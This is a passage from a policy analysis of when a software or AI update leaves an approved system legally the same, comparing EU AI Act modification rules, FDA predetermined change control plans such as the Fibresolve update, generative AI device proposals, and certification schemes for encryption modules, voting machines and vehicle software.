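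The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. A company whose modification does reach it has to document the modification, including any new training data, but not the whole model.

It is unclear how rigid the criterion is. The guidelines present it as an indication of significant change, which leaves room to catch a modification that uses little compute but changes the model drastically. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Yet the same FAQ describes the guidelines as non-binding, leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice and states that each case must be assessed individually.

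### Ferrario's account of identity

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act commits regulators to a view of when an updated high-risk system is still the same system. On this account, the conformity assessment establishes what the system is, monitoring after sale checks whether it remains that system, and a substantial modification makes it a legally new one.

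Ferrario's own account builds on work by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who identify an artefact by what it is designed to do and by the setting in which people use and judge it. Ferrario describes the setting as a list of commitments, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, each with a way of measuring it. A system counts as the same one on two dates if it has the same function, the same commitments and the same overall level of success in meeting them. Each level is a broad band, so small fluctuations within it don't make the system a different one.

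Ferrario applies his account to an imaginary emergency department that uses an AI system to sort patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the system nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system. Many of the clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless for talking to families. On Ferrario's account, the clinicians are probably right, because the list of commitments has changed and the system therefore no longer persists unless the provider had planned for those changes.

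This account explains better than a comparison of accuracy figures why the clinicians might want a new assessment, but two of its features are harder to accept as a legal rule. Read literally, it means that a system ceases to exist when it moves up a level as well as down, although a system that improves greatly may still comply. Ferrario also favours a combined score in which strength in one commitment can make up for a temporary decline in another. In the hiring tool, a gain in accuracy could then hide a widening gap between men and women. Ferrario would require providers to declare and justify their weightings, which would at least let critics see the trade-off, but the Act's requirements are separate, and exceeding one does not excuse failing another.

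### Hard cases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They share one underlying model, so they are the same system if judged by weights. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If judged by behaviour, they are probably the same on ordinary requests but should differ sharply on the guarded subjects, as Anthropic intends. Their intended users also differ. Under the Commission's guidelines they would presumably count as one model, because the same company did all the later work that separates them.

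Ferrario finds that the Act has no explicit test, even for high-risk systems, of whether two products count as the same at a given time. He gives the example of an airport authority choosing between two face-recognition systems from one vendor. They use the same underlying models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. Officials consider them the same product for queues of waiting passengers, and the vendor disagrees. The issue becomes more serious if one fails, because authorities must then decide whether an order to correct or withdraw it also covers the other.

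For Fable and Mythos, asking which evidence applies to both is more useful than asking whether they are the same. A test of what the model can do in biology with few safeguards applies to both, because Fable has the same underlying abilities. A test of how much dangerous help a member of the public can get from Fable provides little evidence about Mythos. If an auditor wrote only "we tested the 5.2 model", readers could not tell which kind of evidence they had.

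A provider can also change the safeguards on a model already in use, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new filter and unchanged weights. The model is still the same by its weights and under the Commission's guidelines, but a system built on it may not be the same system. Schnurr lists reconfigured filters among the changes that can alter a high-risk system's risk profile, and the effects can be unexpected. For example, a stricter biology filter might block the CV of an applicant who used to transport laboratory samples, so that the hiring tool returns no score.

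The tests also give different results for a rewritten system prompt. Pacchiardi and colleagues class prompts, tools and methods of choosing words as leaving the model unchanged, even when they improve its performance. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the whole system, so they cover the prompt. Schnurr counts revised prompts that unlock new capabilities among the relevant changes, and discusses a personnel department that adjusts scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. This may shift the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, but Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. It would be hard to defend a rule under which adding a sentence to the prompt never counts as substantial but a small retraining run might.

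When a supplier changes a foundation model (a large general model on which others build), a product built on it can change without any action by the company legally responsible for the product. Khan and Saeed consider a patient-facing triage tool whose supplier retrains the underlying model, which changes how the tool ranks patients and when it escalates a case. They would treat this as a substantial modification, return to the last validated version and reassess. Under the Commission's guidelines, though, the retrained model is still the same model, so one update can make the product legally new without making the model legally new. Returning to the validated version is possible only while the supplier still offers it.

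A component can stop working as approved even if nobody has changed it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates surgical risk and passes the result to others, including one that sets alarm thresholds for patients on the ward. Under a change plan declared in advance, the maker of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The ward system now receives scores unlike those used to validate it and may perform worse. Each system still passes its own test of whether it is the one that was approved, so only a test of the whole pathway would reveal the problem.

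### Twenty small steps

Suppose the hiring tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of test applications when it is approved, and the employer must seek a new assessment if an update scores more than one percentage point below the version it replaces. Twenty updates that each lose exactly one point would lower the tool's score to 70% without requiring a new assessment. If the employer had to compare each update with the approved version instead, the second update would require one, because its score of 88% would be below the 89% limit.

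Let s₀ be the approved score and sₖ the score after update k. If each update is compared with the previous one, so that sₖ ≥ sₖ₋₁ − 1, the score can fall by n points over n updates. Comparing each update with the approved system instead, so that sₖ ≥ s₀ − 1, limits the total loss to one point, however many updates there are. This limit lasts only until the next approval, because an assessor who accepts a lower score, such as 88%, makes it the new baseline.

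Comparing an update with the original is also easier than comparing it with the previous version. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a drop from 90% to 89% takes about 14,700 test applications per version, while detecting a drop from 90% to 70% takes about 60. An employer that tests each update against the last on a few hundred applications will probably miss every one-point drop.

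The choice of measure matters when a system has several abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes in each ability, partly because successive changes in the same direction then accumulate. If twenty losses of one point each are spread evenly across four abilities, the sum is twenty points, but the largest change in any one ability is five. A ten-point limit on the largest change would therefore allow this decline.

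Ferrario's levels solve part of the problem, because their boundaries do not move with each update. But if a level is broad, a system's performance can fall a long way over successive updates without leaving it. In a toy example from *Update Opacity*, which Ferrario wrote with Hatherley, the boundaries are at 90% and 68% accuracy, so a system that started at 89% could lose 20 percentage points and stay in the same level. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that changes within a level can matter to users, and they would handle them through disclosure rather than a new assessment.

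The AI Act's text suggests that the original system is the baseline, since it refers to what the provider foresaw in the initial assessment and to the purpose assessed there. But it defines a substantial modification as "a change", so a provider could consider each update alone and conclude every time that a one-point decline does not affect compliance. Monitoring after sale offers some protection, because providers must check that the system still meets the requirements, whatever caused a decline. Schnurr also suggests a periodic review of whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. The paper warns about the extra work, but a yearly comparison with stored results from the original would take far less work than a full assessment of every update.

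### When the baseline goes out of date

A fixed baseline also has a weakness, because the conditions in which it was measured change. The emergency department's original tests predate the outbreak, so a version retrained for the new patients might score worse on them but be safer to use. Holding the provider to those tests would then penalise a good update. *Update Opacity* notes that fixed thresholds are often inadequate where conditions keep changing, and that engineers have turned to thresholds that adapt to recent data. But an adaptive threshold brings back the problem of small steps, because a standard that follows the system's recent performance makes a slow decline look normal.

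Keeping the requirement separate from the test cases removes much of this conflict. The employer's applications from June 2026 will go out of date as job descriptions change and applicants find new ways to write CVs, but those changes are no reason to alter a three-point limit on the gap between men and women. The employer can renew the test cases, run old and new cases together for a while and record why it replaced the old ones, without relaxing the limit. An accuracy requirement is harder to keep fixed, because 90% on difficult new cases may be better than 92% on easy old ones. To compare the models fairly, the employer would also need to test the original on the new cases, and the supplier may have retired it.

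Lawyers might reply that this is not unusual, because courts and agencies routinely draw such lines case by case. EU medicines law lets an applicant rely on another product's trials if the two are "essentially similar", and device law has a comparable notion of equivalence. Regulators have worked with such terms for years, although Ferrario complains that they lack precision. The one-third criterion also shows the drawback of precision, since it ignores changes that transform a model with little compute, even though it is easy to apply. Schnurr wants lists of examples and perhaps some numerical thresholds, but expects case-by-case judgement to remain necessary.

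The reply is a good answer to a demand for an exact definition of sameness, but it is weaker on who would make the judgement. A provider normally decides, at least at first, whether its own update is substantial, and it bears the cost if the update is. If it decides the update isn't substantial, there may be no case for anyone else to examine. Judging updates one at a time also lets twenty small losses go unnoticed. An authority reviewing the fourteenth update needs the results from the approved original, and it will have them only if somebody required the provider to keep them.

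## Approving changes in advance: medical devices

A regulator can settle some disputes about updates early by approving changes before anyone makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA accepts both, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. At least one American company has already updated an AI diagnostic under its plan and published the results. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes, but it does not yet apply.

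### The default rule and locked algorithms

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing describes device law as a way to evaluate a device at one point in time, on the expectation that the device will stay largely unchanged.

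After authorisation, the maker has to assess each planned change. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker generally has to file a new 510(k), or a supplement to its premarket approval, and wait for the FDA to clear or approve it. If not, the maker records the change and its reasoning under its quality system, the internal procedures that device law requires, and goes ahead.

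Retraining fits this rule badly. Retraining a model on new scans may change the result for any patient, so the maker can hardly call the change insignificant without testing it. A large improvement in those tests also counts as a significant effect. Makers therefore have good reason to lock their algorithms, fixing the weights at authorisation and saving improvements for an occasional new submission.

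An advantage of a locked device is that the version in the hospital is the one the FDA reviewed. But a locked model cannot adapt when hospitals buy new scanners or see different patients. A plan can let the maker replace one locked version with another that has passed agreed tests.

### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA proposed change plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. The law firm Covington & Burling notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, when the agency had no statute or formal guidance on them. The agency developed its policy through decisions on individual devices.

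In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer change a device without a supplemental application if the change is consistent with an approved plan. The section covers all devices, with or without software. It mentions only the premarket approval and 510(k) routes, but the FDA also accepts plans through De Novo.

The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, a final version in December 2024 and the current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Developing the guidance took six years, but the delay mattered less because the FDA could accept a good plan before the guidance was finished. The guidance is still only a recommendation, so a maker can use another approach that satisfies the statute.

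### What a plan contains

The FDA recommends three parts, which it set out in the December 2024 version of the guidance.

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
2. The *modification protocol* gives the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and it includes the acceptance criteria that an update has to meet.
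3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

Assessing the changes together matters because of the problem of small steps described in the previous section. A maker that plans five updates has to consider what the device will be like after all five.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. In its plan, it could list retraining on scans from two more makes of scanner, and promise to release the retrained version only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes on a named test set. It could not usefully list "improvements as technology advances", because every listed change needs its own methods and measures. The FDA has not published a complete list of acceptable changes, so its reviewers decide case by case. Plans are optional and cover only changes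 that would otherwise need a new submission.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, explains how makers should use a plan. The maker first checks that the plan lists the change, then that it has followed the protocol and that the updated device meets the performance criteria. If all of this is true, the maker documents the update and releases it.

If the update fails its criteria, it falls outside the plan and the default rule applies again. In most cases the maker then needs a new submission to release it, because the plan contains only changes significant enough to need one. The maker can also abandon the update, or rework it and test again. Repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad update will pass by chance. If a protocol gives an unacceptably bad update a 5% chance of passing, and a maker tries twenty such updates, each on fresh test data, there is about a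 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). A careful protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least require the maker to record them all.

A plan also applies to only one version of the device. If the maker significantly changes the device in a way the plan did not list, it must resubmit the plan for the new version. Anyone who seeks a 510(k) by comparing a new device with one that has a plan must use the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the maker updated later. This FDA rule prevents gradual decline from one product to the next.

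### Fibresolve: an update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest CT scans. When scans are inconclusive, doctors may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death, so a reliable answer from software would be valuable. The FDA authorised the first version and a change plan through the De Novo route in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the software's developers, describes the first update.

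Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the two models' results, but uses version 1 if any of these three patient details is missing.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as the original device. Its sensitivity, the share of IPF patients it identifies, had to be above 30%, and its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly clears, had to be above 80%. Version 2 also had to be *non-inferior* to version 1, meaning the data had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more on either measure.

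The developers tested both versions on the 300 patients they had used to validate version 1. Of these, 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases, and surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases. None of the 300 had been in the training data.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
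| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 passed. Its sensitivity across all patients was 3.6 points higher, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so a ten-point loss was very unlikely. The interval for specificity ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.7.

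The evidence that version 2 is better is much weaker than the evidence that it is not much worse. Version 2 found three more cases of IPF and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues accept that the improvement is modest and not statistically significant. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients with well-preserved lung function.

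The ten-point margin is generous for a device that finds 41% of cases, because if it lost ten points it would miss about a quarter of the patients it now finds. The developers based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1. A smaller original study would have produced a wider interval, so under this method weaker evidence leads to a looser limit. The fixed targets of 30% and 80% are a second safeguard and should not change between updates.

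It is less clear which version a later update would have to match. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues refer in some places to the originally authorised version and in others to the prior version. These are the same for the first update but differ from the second update onward. If each update were compared only with the version before it, small losses could accumulate.

Reusing the 300 patients made the comparison inexpensive and precise, since any difference between the results must come from the software. But the scans and records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would perform on patients seen in 2026. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who know where version 1 failed may choose changes that happen to help on those patients, even if they never train on them. The paper lists the reuse as a limitation. A plan covering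 many updates would eventually need new cases.

Even so, this is a good example of a written approval that stays valid after a device changes. The FDA had agreed to the test in advance, the maker ran it, and the result is public. The update was also an easy case, because Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no answer to one question, doctors can usually establish the right answer, and the company controls both versions.

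### Why few devices have a plan

Most makers of AI devices have not used this option. In a research letter, Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The first of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023, and the sample excludes any that the FDA accepted before 2023.

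Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the public information about each plan: the list of modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. They found all four for 72% of the plans. The FDA may have seen more than it published, so a plan may contain elements that are missing from its public record. But a hospital that wants to know what its supplier may change has to rely on the public record.

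Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions for use, about a third used messages in the software itself, 30% used direct written messages to users and 18% used release notes. Many used more than one method. Updating the instructions is a weak form of notice on its own, because a radiologist who has used a device for two years has little reason to reread them.

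Several explanations for the low uptake are plausible:

- A maker has to foresee its changes and design tests for them before it has sold anything, which may lengthen the first review.
- The final guidance came out in December 2024, when two of the study's three years were nearly over.
- Some makers may never intend to change their devices significantly, and minor changes do not need a plan.
- For some changes, a new 510(k) may be less trouble than a plan.
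- A plan loses much of its value if the maker expects to make other significant changes, because it would then have to submit the plan again.

The study does not establish which of these matters most. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that a company need not be familiar with the FDA to obtain one. They consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to "unidentified barriers".

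The 5.4% is also a share of devices, not of updates. It would be no cause for concern if most of the other devices never needed a significant change, but patients would have missed out on useful improvements if the makers held them back. Finding out which happened would require asking makers which updates they shelved and why.

### When a supplier changes the model

Approving changes in advance works only if the maker decides when its device changes. But if a device, such as an app that advises patients whether to seek emergency care, is built on a rented foundation model, the supplier can change the device by updating the model.

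On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on this problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. Officials are considering several ideas that could work together, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry them out.

The FDA would place each function on a risk grid according to how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports that the agency's examples include advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which is low risk, and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency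 care, which is high risk. The FDA would look at what the output leads people to do, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk of an instruction. This could make updates harder to classify, because a new model that gave firmer advice would move an app that advises on chest pain up the grid even if the maker had not changed the app's stated purpose.

The FDA is considering competency assessment for conversational devices because they can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. The approach is modelled on how doctors qualify: the maker first tests the device on a set of abilities, then confirms the results in realistic use. Innolitics lists ten elements for the first stage, with three on safety, four on clinical skill, two on consistent performance across situations and patient groups, and one on multi-step tasks. For the emergency-care app, testers would check whether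 it misses emergencies and whether it sends too many people to hospital. Refusing too many appropriate questions would also count as a failure.

The second stage might use old patient records, actors playing patients, or a trial run in which the device produces answers that nobody acts on. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective clinical study. The maker would have to test the finished device, with its own prompts and filters, not just the foundation model.

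The results of the first assessment could serve as a baseline. After updating the model, prompts, filters or sources, the maker would repeat the tests and compare the results. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes options ranging from only documenting the change in the maker's quality system to getting the FDA's authorisation first. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover some changes in between. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that makers may find it difficult to specify changes to generative AI fully in advance.

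The FDA also asks how makers should detect and respond to changes by a supplier, and suggests contracts and technical controls. A contract could require notice of updates, and the maker could pin a snapshot so that the device keeps the old weights while the maker tests the new ones. But suppliers retire snapshots, and if testing and FDA review took longer than the notice period, the maker would have to withdraw the device or run it on a model not yet approved for it. Pinning also would not stop the supplier from changing its servers.

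The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat its tests periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for declining performance. Other AI systems might do some of the monitoring, though somebody would have to evaluate them too.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose the app has 10,000 conversations a day and an update makes it give dangerous advice in one of every 2,000, or five a day. If clinicians review a random 1% of conversations, they will see one dangerous answer every 20 days on average, by which time about 100 patients will have received one. Reviewing the conversations most likely to involve an emergency would work better, but only if the maker can identify them.

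A supplier could give the FDA confidential information about its model in a foundation model master file, which a device maker could cite in its own application without seeing the contents. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product.

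A master file would help with the first review, since device makers often know little about the models they rent. It would help less with later changes. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA itself refers to suppliers' "limited incentive to disclose". The file would also describe the model as of a particular date, so it would be useful after an update only if the supplier revised it. A binding promise to notify device makers of changes would probably help them more than a detailed description of a model that the supplier may soon replace.

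### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device

Two sources appear to disagree about whether any such device has reached the market. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA "does not appear" to have authorised one. It noted that in March the agency had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which is not permission to sell. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared a device from the company UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025, and describes it as a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise.

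The disagreement probably comes down to what counts as a generative AI device. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's device converses with the user but contains a deterministic protocol that follows fixed rules. It would count under a definition that covers any device containing a language model, but might not under one that requires the clinical output to come from the model. The Congressional Research Service does not discuss UpDoc, so it may also have missed the clearance. The FDA appears to have cleared at least one device containing a language model, but neither source names an authorised device in which the model itself decides on treatment.

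UpDoc's design also suggests a way to make updates easier to approve. If fixed rules produce the clinical decision, a new language model cannot change those rules. It can still misunderstand a patient and pass the wrong information to the rules, but the maker can test for that by checking whether the information matches what the patient said. This is a much narrower task than judging all the medical advice the model might give.

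### What the comments dispute

RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments on the discussion paper and describes their advice as competing. One dispute is about who should be responsible for a device's performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, because those companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This is a fair point, particularly for updates, since a doctor cannot test a new model version between appointments. But a device maker that rents its model may not be able to see much of it either, so holding the maker responsible works only if it can get information from its supplier.

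The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supports a risk grid but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It worries that small differences in how makers describe devices could lead to very different duties, and that makers would then design around the grid's boundaries. It also objects to the word "competency", which could suggest general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

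The objection to "competency" concerns substance as well as wording. An examiner can test a medical student on a sample of cases because a person's ability tends to carry over to similar ones. A language model may fail on a case very like one it has just handled well, and an update may change which cases it fails on. Repeating the same benchmark would miss this change if the new failures were on cases the benchmark doesn't cover. The FDA's proposal partly addresses this by including tests with reworded questions and long conversations, but the Chamber is right that a good overall score should not replace evidence about a particular task.

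Opinion is also divided on whether companies should be able to provide less evidence before sale in exchange for more afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade in an article, arguing that a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The article's author had proposed such a trade at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024. Innolitics sells this kind of work, and companies would save money before launch, but it is right that a premarket study measures a single version. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will agree, because the agency has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make it.

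The trade would also require companies to accept strict monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in real use, the industry group AdvaMed opposed new universal requirements and said existing quality rules were enough. Lenz points out that those rules require a maker to verify a device again after a design change, but a generative device can get worse without any distinct change that would trigger the duty. If the FDA relaxed its demands before sale and left monitoring to the existing rules, patients would bear the extra uncertainty and nobody would have to check how the devices performed.

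Lenz also objects that the FDA does not explain how makers should derive acceptance criteria for devices whose outputs vary. This is probably the most important gap for advance approval, because a plan without a clear criterion lets the maker decide what counts as a pass.

### Listing changes and measuring their effects

Advance approval works best when a maker can list its changes and measure their effects. General-purpose models make both difficult, but listing is the easier problem to solve. The maker of the emergency-care app cannot know how its supplier will change the next model, but it can list "replacement with the supplier's next version" as one change, promise to test the whole device before switching, and keep the old version if the new one fails. The FDA would then be approving a test more than a description of the change, so the test would have to be good enough to catch whatever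 the supplier had altered.

Such a test can require thousands of cases. Suppose the plan requires the app to miss fewer than one emergency in 1,000. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n emergencies is roughly (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tester who sees none can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The maker would therefore need about 3,000 emergencies without a miss for every update. The Fibresolve developers needed 300 patients in total, because they were comparing much larger rates on one yes-or-no question.

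Testing many abilities at once also produces more false alarms, as daily monitoring does. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an update that made nothing worse would fail at least one test about 40% of the time. The maker could loosen each test, but would then miss more real declines. The maker would need to decide in advance which failures should block a release and which should only lead to further testing.

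These are reasons to limit what a plan covers, but they do not rule out plans for generative AI. If a device uses a language model to turn a doctor's dictation into a fixed set of measurements, a tester can check its outputs against the recording. The tester has no comparable reference for a device that answers any medical question, even if both devices use the same model. The FDA's idea of matching evidence to the function therefore seems better than a special rule for everything that contains a language model.

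The maker also needs enough control to delay a change until it has the test results. With a fixed model version and a long notice period, it can follow a plan much as the makers of Fibresolve did. If the supplier can replace the model overnight, the maker can only measure the effects afterwards, however good its plan is. The FDA could then require a fallback, such as an older model on the maker's own servers or a simpler set of rules. Fibresolve already has a fallback for patients whose breathing measurements are missing.

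## Licences and certificates: approving a version, an update process, a firm or a practitioner

A change plan extends an approval to some future versions, but the approval still covers only one device. Other authorities have tried approving something that lasts longer than a version, such as the maker's procedure for issuing updates or the maker itself. Some health researchers propose licensing medical AI much as states license clinicians. The choice of what to approve determines what happens to the permission when the software changes.

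| Permission covers | Example | Effect of an update | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version | Encryption software, voting machines | The new version needs its own approval | Known faults stay in use |
| An update process | Vehicle software | The maker classifies the update and seeks approval only for some | The maker classifies it wrongly |
| A firm | The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot | The firm faces a shorter review, or none | A good firm releases a bad update |
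| A practitioner | Proposed licences for medical AI | The licence continues | A new model inherits the old one's record |

### Encryption software and voting machines

US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with encryption modules (the hardware or software that does the encrypting) that have passed tests under the FIPS 140 standard. Each certificate names the tested version and the environment in which a laboratory tested it. According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), a notice from the US standards agency that helps run the validation programme, a patched version of a module has no validation because nobody has tested the changed code. The original version keeps its validation.

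An agency can therefore be using a module that has a valid certificate and a publicly known security hole, and the certificate will not cover the patched version. NIST strongly recommends patching and having the new version validated quickly. It also says that its validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to decide for an agency whether to patch. The advice is sensible, but staff who follow it may have to explain to an auditor why they are running unvalidated encryption.

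Approval can take a long time. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, submitted its modules for Ubuntu 22.04 in September 2023. In 2024 it counted more than 300 modules awaiting approval under FIPS 140-3, the newest edition of the standard, and only 20 approved. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that modules wait close to two years before review begins, and that a full certification takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000.

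NIST has responded with shorter routes to validation. Its *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists a dozen kinds of submission, including one for fixing publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and one for changes that do not affect security. NIST also introduced interim validation for modules submitted before January 2024. According to HCAI, a California health agency, an interim certificate lasts two years and a normal one five. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that NIST agreed in May 2024 to accept vulnerability fixes for interim certificates, so vendors can patch a module during those two years.

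Interim validation was temporary. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, from the testing laboratory atsec, gives a submission deadline of 1 December 2024 and a planned rate of 24 ordinary reviews a month from January 2025. At that rate, reviewing 300 modules would take just over a year, even if vendors submitted no more.

Voting machines had a similar problem. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems, and until late 2019 it did not accept any software change as minor. In its *Written Comment for Election Security Forum* (2019), the digital rights group CDT told the commission that certification had delayed critical security updates for months or years. Certification was slow and expensive, so vendors had good reason to put updates off. Election officials in Pennsylvania had recently bought new equipment whose software would stop receiving security updates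 soon after delivery. CDT accepted the reason for the strict rule, that a seemingly harmless change can have unintended effects.

Three months later, the EAC's *NOC 19-01* (2019) allowed small software changes without full recertification. The change must affect a discrete component, leave the vote-counting logic alone and need less than about 100 hours of laboratory work. The commission still approves each change in writing, and it records the digital fingerprints of the new software so the certificate continues to identify an exact version.

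This route can be very fast. EAC's *CBG-CV25-9* (2026) records a change that let Clear Ballot's software use a sensor already in its certified machines. The company filed the change on 20 August 2026, and the commission approved it the next day, in time for the November election. Some of the laboratory's work may fall outside that one day.

Certificates that never expire can also outlast support for the systems they cover. The EAC acknowledged in *NOC 26-01* (January 2026) that it had no established way to rescind a voting system's certification when the system could no longer be supported. Under the new procedure, a system reaches the end of its life only when its manufacturer has stopped supporting it and no jurisdiction uses it in federal elections. A system that will never receive another patch can therefore remain certified under this procedure as long as one jurisdiction still uses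 it in those elections.

The commission has also begun a review of equipment that runs out-of-date commercial software. In *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump's Bidding on Voting Machines*, the campaign group Free Speech For People objects that decertifying this equipment could disrupt the midterm elections, and suspects a partisan motive. Whatever the motive, withdrawing a certificate from a machine in use improves security only if the county can replace it with a better one before polling day.

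The quick approval routes for changes to encryption and voting software would be hard to copy for AI models, because they depend on showing which part of the software has changed. Retraining can alter numbers throughout a model, so a laboratory could not certify that the rest is untouched. A system prompt is a separate component, but changing it can affect answers on many subjects, as happened when retired instructions returned to Grok in July 2025. A minor-change rule for AI would have to depend on how much the model's measured behaviour changed, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

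### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation No. 156

Carmakers send software updates, often over the air, to vehicles that authorities have already approved. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, has authorities approve the way a manufacturer handles these updates. An authority first assesses the manufacturer's software update management system, the procedures by which it identifies, tests, records and delivers updates. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, but the authority can withdraw it earlier. If the certificate expires, vehicles that are already approved keep their approval.

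The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes this as very different from conventional vehicle regulation. According to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment and agency staff conduct interviews. The agency also tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe.

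Driving Vision News' *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights* (2026) gives an example of an update that is hard to classify. A camera decides when a car's high beams switch on, and another UN regulation, R48, defines how they must behave. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the camera's image recognition and wants to send the new version to cars on the road. Regulation 156 requires it to have a process for answering several questions and recording the answers:

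1. Does the update affect any system that has type approval (permission to sell that type of vehicle)? The high beams do have it.
2. Does the update change the parameters that define the system or that the authority used in approving it?
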